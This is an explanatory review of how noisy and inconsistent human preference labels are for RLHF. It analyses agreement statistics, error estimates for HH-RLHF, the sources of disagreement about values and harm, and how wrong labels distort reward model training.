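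In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 people in the main analysis split 53% to 47% on one pair of patients, so two people picked at random would agree only about half the time. Yet each person gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time on average. The average and spread of these rates imply that two answers by the same person would match roughly 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement on that pair therefore came from stable differences between people.

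Participants sometimes departed from their usual choice when they saw the same pair of patients again, but carelessness is an unlikely cause. For the same pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on the others. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. The Bradley-Terry formula would predict this if each person had their own set of scores. But choosing between two patients described by five facts is much simpler than choosing between chatbot answers, so the 80% figure should not be applied to preference labels.

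Asking labellers the same question twice won't reveal errors they make consistently. A labeller who always picks the longer answer, for example, will pass a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that two labellers may interpret an instruction differently but consistently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and the other taking it to mean emotionally supportive. A retest can therefore separate random noise from stable judgement, but it can't show whether a stable judgement reflects a difference of opinion or a systematic error.

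Inconsistency can also mean that the person had no preference to record. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people score answers from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had scored nearly identical material twice. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the model offers to help, and it is hard to say which of those scores would be the error.

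### Chance correction and ties

Many papers report Cohen's kappa in place of a raw agreement rate. It applies the correction for chance from the previous section, but takes the chance rate from how often labellers use each option, not from the number of options. Dsouza and Kovatchev provide a case to work through. Their students could choose answer A, answer B or no preference, and they did so 43%, 37% and 20% of the time. Two people answering at random in those proportions would match with probability 0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20², or 0.36. The students matched 59% of the time, so kappa is (0.59 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), which is also 0.36. (Strictly, Cohen's kappa uses each labeller's own proportions, and pooling them gives a close relative called Scott's pi.)

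Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40 because they weighted each disagreement by its size. In their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that weighted measures may suit many labelling tasks better, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

Kappa, like raw agreement, is not an error rate. With two equally popular options, OpenAI's 72% agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.44. If labellers make errors independently and each label is right with probability p, kappa equals (2p − 1)², so 83% of labels are right. In the coin-flip model, where labellers guess on unclear pairs, 0.44 is the share of pairs that are clear.

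Letting labellers mark ties shows how much of their disagreement is mild. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave different answers on 41% of pairs. They had opposite preferences on 19%, and on the other 22% one student had a preference and the other had none. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) similarly compares trained in-house labellers with hired members of the public on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, and on the other 25.5% only one group saw a difference.

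If a developer had forced those labellers to choose, and the ones who saw a tie had guessed, about half of the 25.5% would have become opposite labels, raising outright disagreement from 4.5% to at least 17% without anyone's judgement getting worse. Part of the disagreement in forced-choice data therefore comes from not letting labellers report a tie.

### Estimates for HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is the dataset for which researchers have published the most noise estimates, and these vary widely. The agreement figures already allow a range. When two groups differ in accuracy, the equation for independent slips becomes

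2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

where p is the crowdworkers' accuracy and q is the researchers'. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. If the two groups were equally accurate, about a quarter of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. If the researchers were always right, 37% were.

Wu found a lower agreement rate, with 50 participants matching the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time. This implies that about a third of the labels are wrong if participants and the original crowdworkers were equally accurate. But some of the mismatch probably reflects different criteria, because Wu's participants simply picked the better response, whereas the original workers judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harm. All of these calculations also count sincere disagreement as error.

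Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the labels against eight other reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. They counted how many gave the chosen answer the higher score. All eight agreed with the label on 37% of pairs, one to three agreed on 18.7%, and none agreed on 7.1%. The last two groups together give the often-quoted figure of over 25%. Wang and colleagues at Fudan also got about 25%, using reward models in a different way.

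This method assumes the committee's verdict is correct. Eight models can share a bias, especially if they learned from overlapping data, and the committee will then reject accurate labels that conflict with that bias. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people re-examine 40 pairs from each of four levels of committee support. Unlike the original workers, these reviewers could say that both responses were good or both were bad. They agreed with the original label more often as the committee's support for it rose, so the committee's votes carry information about whether a label is accurate.

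The re-examination also showed that a rejected label is not always a mistake. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs where the full committee of eight models and most of the human reviewers opposed the original label. They classed 64% of these as plain mislabelling. The rest involved taste, different standards, or two answers that were both harmful or irrelevant. The whole committee opposed the label in only 7.1% of the dataset, so plain mistakes in that group make up less than 5% of all labels, though other groups will contain some. The committee opposed 39% of the harmlessness labels and 21% of the helpfulness labels. Reviewers often found both answers bad in the harmlessness data, and neither label is right when two answers are equally bad.

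*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate. The paper used Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. But it flagged only 3.6% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

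Human carelessness cannot easily explain that pattern, because people labelled both HelpSteer and HH-RLHF. The data format is a better explanation. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on individually labelled answers rather than pairs. They counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu reports, so they appear to have split each pair into one answer labelled good and one labelled bad. But HH-RLHF workers judged only which answer in a pair was better, so both answers may have been excellent or both terrible.

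Splitting pairs in this way produces apparent errors even when every label is right. Suppose each pair consists of two answers drawn at random. An answer that is better than 70% of all answers will win 70% of its comparisons. A classifier given only this answer does best by predicting a win, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over answers of every quality, the best possible predictions disagree with 25% of correct labels. This rate rises towards 50% as the two answers in each pair become closer in quality, and answers to the same prompt from similar models are often close. Cleanlab's rule for flagging labels is more selective than this, so the calculation does not reproduce the 39%, but it shows that the 39% cannot be treated as the share of labels that are wrong.

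HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF provide ratings of individual answers, which a classifier can learn to predict without comparing them with other answers. Cleanlab's low error estimates for these datasets do not prove that the ratings are accurate. If labellers consistently overrate long answers, the classifier will learn to do the same, so its predictions will match the inflated ratings and Cleanlab will not flag them.

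## Why do people disagree when they judge values?

Two labellers may choose different answers because one of them made a mistake, because they wanted different things, or because neither had a strong preference. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of disagreement in language data, traces disagreements to the material, the design of the task and the people judging. These causes can combine. For example, readers with different backgrounds may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

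### Close answers and competing qualities

Even the researchers in OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries often disagreed when two summaries were similar. They agreed least, about 65% of the time, when both summaries came from the same trained policy, compared with about 80% when one came from a model and the other from the person who wrote the post. The researchers had written the labelling instructions, so they are very unlikely to have misunderstood them.

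Two answers can also differ in content and still be close in overall quality. Seven of OpenAI's labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she feared that trying on dresses would make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law, who was coming to help. She was also struggling to organise her bridal party. Summary A said she was unsure whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party would get things done. Summary B said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

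OpenAI's researchers considered A inaccurate because the woman never explicitly says she doubts whether to try on dresses. They considered B accurate but thought it missed the gist. Their instructions ranked six qualities of a good summary roughly by importance, with the essence of the post first and accuracy third, which favours A. But the researchers also wrote that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another. A labeller who treats any false statement as a serious fault has good reason to choose B, and one who reads the woman's anxiety as doubt may see no error in A.

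A small difference in emphasis can reverse a labeller's preference. Suppose option A leads by 2 points on coverage and option B leads by 2 points on accuracy. A labeller who gives coverage 55% of the weight and accuracy the rest prefers A by 0.2 points, while one who gives coverage 45% prefers B by 0.2 points. Neither has made a mistake, and their priorities are almost the same.

The vote does not prove that this is what happened, since seven coin tosses split four to three more than half the time. The researchers also picked this pair from ten disputed ones to illustrate the trade-off, so it shows how a reasoned disagreement can arise, but not how common such disagreements are.

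Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence on how often labellers disagree. They examined pairs of chat answers from two datasets, MultiPref, which has four labellers per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Labellers preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, which near-ties cannot easily explain.

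Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length and level of detail, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some labellers may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed to 14% and 24%. In ordinary chat data, people therefore seem to disagree about style more often than about morals.

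The researchers inferred these causes from the text and did not ask the labellers for their reasons. They agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets. Labellers who disagree about length may not have stable preferences, since people who judged the same replies three days apart often changed their minds.

### Harm without a definition

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) directly tested agreement about harm. They had 324 US crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to provoke chat models into harmful replies, a practice called red teaming. As in the HH-RLHF project, the workers chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn and decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, which the researchers considered too complex and subjective to define.

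They then drew a random sample of 1,000 conversations, half with a model trained by RLHF and half with a model that had only been prompted to behave well. Three reviewers read each conversation and rated, from 0 to 4, how far the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant "say something bad". The attacker had already answered the same question, so each conversation had four ratings.

Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for more than two raters that corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and the rest as failure, and to 0.55 when they left out the attackers' own ratings. They described these results as poor to fair agreement.

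Some of the disagreement was mild. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 the same as a 0 against a 4, which helps explain why the figure rose when the researchers merged the ratings. If about 35% of the attacks succeeded, as the attackers' ratings across the whole project suggest, a kappa of 0.49 means that two people gave the same verdict about 77% of the time. OpenAI's labellers had a kappa of 0.44 when choosing between summaries, so people disagreed no more over yes-or-no judgements of harm than over summaries. The comparison is rough, because some of the conversations were probably clear successes or failures.

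At least two things could explain why the reviewers agreed with each other more than with the attackers. The attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve and may have judged success by that aim. The reviewers shared a Slack channel where they could ask questions and discuss examples, which may have made their standards more similar.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) identified two questions that people can confuse when harm is undefined: whether the model did what the attacker asked, and whether its answer could cause harm. In one of their tests, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The model had complied, but the story was unlikely to deceive anyone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

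The choice of criterion matters most for the answers that researchers care about. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, and all eight agreed on 928. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had judged to be successful attacks. Some of the evaluators' disagreements were plain errors, but people who must interpret "harmful" for themselves also have to choose a criterion.

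A developer could respond by defining harm in detail. That usually raises agreement, but it can also change what the labels measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a UCLA project in which researchers concentrated on getting coders to agree about violence on television. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgement few viewers would share. Detailed rules suit a developer that wants labellers to apply its own policy better than one that wants to learn what the public considers harmful.

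### Missing knowledge, fatigue and drift

Some judgements of harm depend on facts that labellers do not know. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked models how to build bombs and make methamphetamine. Workers needed knowledge of weapons or chemistry to judge how dangerous the replies were, and the researchers did not know which workers had it. Wan and colleagues met a similar problem. An annotator with programming experience could tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

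Two labellers who both want accurate answers can disagree because only one of them notices an error. If neither notices it, they may agree on the worse answer, so missing knowledge can raise agreement as well as lower it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes the result as a gap between people's feedback and their true preferences. This differs from a disagreement about values, because a labeller who learned the missing fact would want to change the label.

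There is less evidence on fatigue. Kraus and Kroll warn that long or complex tasks cause mistakes and recommend short sessions, but they did not measure the effect on preference labels. Pay can also encourage haste. Anthropic paid most of its red-teamers for each set of five conversations, and some of them reused one template to ask for insulting terms for one group after another. This shows that they took shortcuts when writing attacks, but not that they were careless when comparing the replies.

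OpenAI's researchers checked for drift, a gradual change in the standards labellers apply. Most batches in the 2020 project included some comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries by the people who wrote the posts. If labellers' standards had shifted, the share preferring the human summaries would probably have changed too, but it stayed roughly constant. The check could have missed changes that cancelled out or affected only other kinds of pair, but it gives no sign that drift caused much of the disagreement in that project.

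### Differences between people

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) examined how closely disagreement about harm relates to people's backgrounds. They asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They chose these prompts, most of them borderline, from a set that a language model had written to cover the whole range of harm. Participants also answered questions about their backgrounds, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

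People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. One such prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that might come from a researcher or from someone at risk. The content of the prompts, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Personal traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful.

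These percentages understate the role of background in disagreement, because much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between prompts. For example, nearly everyone rates a question about trafficking children as worse than one about the weather. Disagreement is only the variation among people rating the same prompt. If this variation made up half of the total, personal traits would account for about 5% of the disagreement, or 14% in combination.

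The trait figures may also be too high. The model that combined traits used 24 predictors to describe only 100 people, so some of the fit is probably due to chance. It also treated each person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effect of traits, which makes those effects look more certain than they are.

Li and colleagues found that traits also changed how strongly people reacted to particular kinds of harm. Political affiliation, for example, affected how much weight people gave to harm to children. These effects were statistically significant but small, so a developer could not predict most individual judgements from a demographic survey, and recruiting a balanced panel would not make its members agree. The variation that traits don't explain includes both random error and personal views that the survey did not capture.

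### Do experts agree more?

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance or carelessness, experts should agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor scoring guide, which the researchers had calibrated with them beforehand.

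The psychiatrists agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly regard values below 0.40 as unacceptable. The values for the eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm and highest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

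In interviews, one psychiatrist reported prioritizing safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. Their average scores on some factors differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues concluded that the disagreement came from coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies rather than measurement error.

The study had only three psychiatrists, one for each philosophy, so a difference in philosophy is hard to separate from a difference in how harshly each psychiatrist scores. Severity matters less for preference labels, because a psychiatrist who scores every reply a point lower than a colleague can still rank two replies in the same order. The intraclass correlation is also low when replies are similar in quality, as those from recent models plausibly are. The study gives good reason to doubt that expertise guarantees agreement,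 but it does not show how often psychiatrists would disagree about which of two replies is better.

Another mental health study found more agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-experts who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement. They may have agreed because the criteria were clearer or the topic narrower. They may also have lacked the strong clinical views that divided the three psychiatrists, in which case their agreement shows that they could follow the criteria but doesn't show that clinicians would accept their verdicts.

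Averaging over a larger panel makes expert ratings steadier. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each of a set of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. The reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

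where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. For nine experts it gives about 0.69 to 0.76. On the fifth scale, where one expert's reliability was 0.03, nine experts would reach only about 0.22.

A similar panel would probably reproduce a reliable average, but the average may still be a judgement that none of the experts would defend. If a psychiatrist who puts safety first rates a reply 1 out of 5 and another who values engagement rates it 5, their average of 3 matches neither view. Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises".

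OpenAI's 2020 project allows a more direct comparison of experts with hired labellers. On pairs of summaries from one of its early models, the majority choice of three or more trained labellers matched a researcher's choice 84% of the time, while a second researcher matched it 73% of the time. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The likely reason is that voting cancelled out some of the labellers' mistakes.

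The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them find the right answer, for instance when one person pointed out an invented detail that the other had missed. They may also have conformed, with one person deferring to a more confident or senior colleague. Both could happen with the wedding-dress pair. The researchers could reread the post to check whether the woman says she doubts trying on dresses, but they would have to agree on a convention for how heavily one inaccuracy should count against a summary that captures more of the post.

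The researchers had judged many summaries and talked through disagreements with a few early labellers before they wrote the instructions, yet they still often disagreed on pairs they judged separately. A shared standard should have made them agree more on new pairs, so their discussions seem to have settled disputes only one at a time. The researchers could have voted again in private and recorded what had changed their minds, to find out whether they were persuaded by evidence or deferred to each other.

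### Are some labels not preferences at all?

In April 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues argued that researchers debate how to combine people's preferences before checking whether the labels record preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering. For example, people make different choices about the same treatment depending on whether doctors describe a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

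One study places labels on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a person's values. It applies this spectrum to 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points.

| Category | What the label records | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
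| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

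Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for placing labels on this spectrum. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a person's judgements on related items. An answer that changes when the question is repeated suggests a non-attitude, while one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference. None of the four checks detects consistent differences in how people interpret an instruction.

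The 44 cases give limited support to the claim that missing preferences are a particular problem for judgements about values. Only four concerned values, and the researchers classified none of these as non-attitudes, which they found only in routine exchanges and factual questions. Their method made this result likely, because one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that they could not imagine a reason to hold a preference about the case. They acknowledge that the classification required interpretation and that different states of mind can produce the same scores.

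They also looked at rewording in PluriHarms, using three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged to be equivalent. 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave 100 to a request for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. The rate ranged from 5% for two questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor prompts. But one of the reactor prompts mentioned maximising power output, which some people may have taken as a more legitimate aim.

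The detailed results from Ghafouri and colleagues support smaller effects of filtering out inconsistent raters than their paper claims. They report that filtering reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. To test this, they divided the PluriHarms raters at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew panels of five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% appears to add the two counts together, so it includes reversals caused by removing the consistent raters.

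Similarly, the 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. Removing one half moves the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. Even the 17 reversals are hard to interpret without a comparison, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and removing a random half of the raters would reverse some verdicts too.

A larger difficulty is how the researchers measured inconsistency in this analysis. They grouped the prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy and calculated

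inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. The researchers took this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but the prompts within a theme were meant to differ in harmfulness. Suppose one person rates five prompts about privacy at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95, to match the prompts' real severity, and another rates all five between 90 and 95. If both people's ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the first person will have a much higher inconsistency ratio, even if they would give the same ratings a week later.

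The ratio also correlated with a person's average harm rating (−0.65), so people with low ratios tended to judge prompts more harshly. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that unstable raters are more permissive. It could also arise because someone who rates nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Either way, a developer who kept only the half of raters with the lowest ratios would select a stricter panel, and could remove careful people with moderate views along with careless ones.

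Some of the paper's other results support filtering raters by consistency. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so the filter would probably not exclude a particular social group. Most people's ratings also varied less within themes than within random sets of their own ratings, which suggests that their views had some structure. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

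A person can have a preference and still give opposite answers to an identical question. Someone who chooses A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. In the experiment on kidney patients, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, which suggests difficulty more than indifference.

Repeating identical questions would be a fairer basis for filtering, because it does not penalise people for distinguishing between mild and severe cases. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That would be enough to estimate a whole dataset's consistency, but estimates for individuals would be less precise. For someone who repeats their choices 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so a developer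 could easily mistake a fairly steady labeller for an erratic one.

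## What does a wrong label do to a reward model in training?

The damage from a wrong label depends on how many other labels can correct it and whether the errors follow a pattern. With very many labels, random errors make a reward model less confident but don't change how it ranks answers. Real datasets are smaller, and a network that trains on them for long enough can memorize individual wrong labels.

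### Random flips with unlimited labels

Suppose that a share p of labellers would choose answer A over answer B if nobody slipped, and that a fraction e of all labels then flip at random. The recorded share of labels for A is

recorded share = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

The first term counts labels for A that survive, and the second counts labels for B that flip to A. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use this formula with a different e for each pair. If e is the same for every pair, subtracting one half from both sides gives

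recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

As long as the error rate e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive and most labels still favour the answer that most people prefer. At one half the labels carry no information, and above one half most labels favour the other answer. If labellers make errors independently, agreement figures imply error rates of about 17% for OpenAI's summaries and 25% for HH-RLHF, both well below one half.

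Wrong labels do change the scores, however. A reward model that reproduces the recorded share of labels favoring A gives A a lead of log(share ÷ (1 − share)). If a fraction e of labels flip, the recorded share cannot exceed 1 − e even when everyone prefers A, so the lead cannot exceed log((1 − e) ÷ e). The maximum lead is 1.59 when 17% of labels flip and 1.10 when 25% do.

| True gap between two answers | Learned gap with 17% flips | Learned gap with 25% flips |
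|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| No limit | 1.59 | 1.10 |

Wrong labels shrink large reward gaps the most. Gaps of 3 and 5 points differ by 2 points, but when 17% of labels are flipped, the learned gaps differ by less than 0.2. The reward model still scores a bad answer and a terrible one below the better alternative, but it gives the two nearly the same score.

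The ceiling is exact only for a pair considered by itself. A reward model gives each answer one score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A is truly 5 points better than B, B is 5 points better than C, and labellers compare all three pairs equally often with 17% of their labels flipped, the best fit puts A about 1.1 above B and 2.2 above C. The order is right, but relative to the noisy labels the model is underconfident about the neighbouring pairs and overconfident about the outer one.

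Shrinking the gaps between scores can matter even if the order is right. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. That is true if a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is less true of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which weighs the score against the distance from the starting model. When the gaps shrink, the penalty counts for more and the policy improves less. The developer can compensate by lowering β, the weight on the penalty, but that stretches all gaps equally and does not restore the difference between a bad answer and a terrible one.

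Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that matches the recorded labels often enough will mostly get the true order right, provided labellers are more reliable when the true gap between two responses is wider. The proof requires the model to match more than 85% of the labels. OpenAI's and Meta's reward models matched between about 63% and 72% of new labels, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

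Random flips also slow learning. According to *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from comparisons, independent flips multiply the average update by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels flipped, but don't reduce the variation from one label to the next. If 25% of labels are flipped, the average update is half as large, so on close pairs a developer would need about four times as many labels to get an equally clear signal. If 17% are flipped, the developer would need about 2.3 times as many.

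Purely random label flips weaken the preferences a reward model learns, but reverse them only when the error rate is above one half. Experiments with artificial noise mostly fit this account. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noise-free choice. The results still followed the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts, though a little less closely, perhaps because more comparisons were needed to average out the noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%.

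### Why contradicted labels take over

A typical preference dataset compares each answer with only one other answer, once, so if that label is wrong, only labels on similar pairs can offset its effect. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous chat models. The Arena had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, counting each vote for both models compared.

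How hard a label pulls on the network depends on the current margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. Differentiating the loss gives

pull = sigmoid(−margin)

A label that the model already fits well, with a margin of +5.86, has a pull of 0.003. If the model strongly contradicts the label and the margin is −5.86, the pull is 0.997, about 350 times as strong. The loss is the same whether the label or the model is wrong.

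At the start of training, all margins are near zero and every label has a pull of about 0.5, so the majority of labels determines the direction of the update. Suppose that every pair has a clearly better answer, that 17% of labels are wrong, and that the network has so far learned only general features, such as whether an answer addresses the question. Its margin is then some number m on correct labels and −m on wrong ones. The wrong labels supply 17% of the total pull when m is 0, 36% when m is 1, and half when m is 1.59, at which point they cancel the pull of the correct labels.

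That balance point is the ceiling from the table. Training would settle there if the network could use only general features, but a network with billions of weights can also use details that occur in only one pair, such as an unusual phrase in the rejected answer. A change that affects only that pair doesn't worsen the fit to any other label, so the network can memorise the wrong label, fitting it as an exception while keeping its general rule. Once the network has memorised the wrong labels, they no longer limit the general features, and the margins on correct labels can also grow past the ceiling. Accuracy on the training labels keeps rising, but accuracy on new pairs can fall because new answers sometimes contain the details that the network tied to a wrong label.

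Pan and colleagues, who produced the Cleanlab estimates for HH-RLHF, make a similar argument. They split the expected loss on an example into a clean part weighted by 1 − e and an erroneous part weighted by the error rate e, and conclude that the erroneous part dominates training where e is high. When the loss is averaged over many labels, this is true only if more than half of them are wrong or the model's margin has already passed the ceiling for that error rate. But when a pair has only one label and that label is wrong, there is no other evidence about the pair to offset it.

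### Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF

Wang and colleagues at Fudan tested how wrong labels affect a reward model in training. They described most of these experiments in an earlier technical report, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers started from Meta's Llama-2-7B and used about 170,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, keeping a tenth for validation. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. For each training pair, they then averaged the ten margins, where a margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on these labels. On OpenAI's summaries, the share was about 15%.

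In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one." The rejected answer suggests dividing the material into smaller parts, setting aside time each day, avoiding distractions and resting well. The chosen answer has no obvious advantage, so the label is probably a mistake. The average margin across the ten models was −5.86, with a standard deviation of 0.75. In another pair, a user asks for help planning an outdoor running routine, and both answers only ask what kind of running or programme the user wants. The average margin was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the sign of the margin depended on the order of the training data.

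To check whether low margins indicate wrong labels, the researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, label the validation pairs. They sorted the pairs by average margin into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in the group with margins closest to zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. The reward models had not trained on these pairs, so they could not have memorised the original labels.

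Next, the researchers sorted the training pairs in the same way, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each.

| Training pairs, from lowest to highest average margin | Accuracy on validation labels |
|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | Below the 50% expected by chance |
| Next fifth | About 50% |
| Remaining three fifths | Clearly above chance |

Models trained on the bottom fifth of pairs with the labels reversed did about as well as models trained on ordinary data. Training on the top tenth did not produce the best model. Training loss fell unusually fast while validation loss rose, which suggests that these pairs shared a simple pattern that the network could learn without learning much else.

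Finally, they trained on the whole dataset for two to three passes. Validation accuracy rose until about step 4,500 and then fell. It also fell on GPT-4's labels and on the subset where GPT-4 and the original labels agreed, so the model had become worse at judging answers, not just at matching faulty validation labels. On the original labels, accuracy stayed between roughly 66% and 71% from step 2,000 onwards, so it fell by a few points at most.

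At 32 comparisons per step, one pass through the training data took about 4,780 steps. Accuracy peaked near the end of the first pass and declined as the network trained on the same labels again, which fits memorisation. Stopping after one pass avoids most of the decline, and Wang and colleagues did this when they chose reward models for reinforcement learning.

### How strong is the diagnosis?

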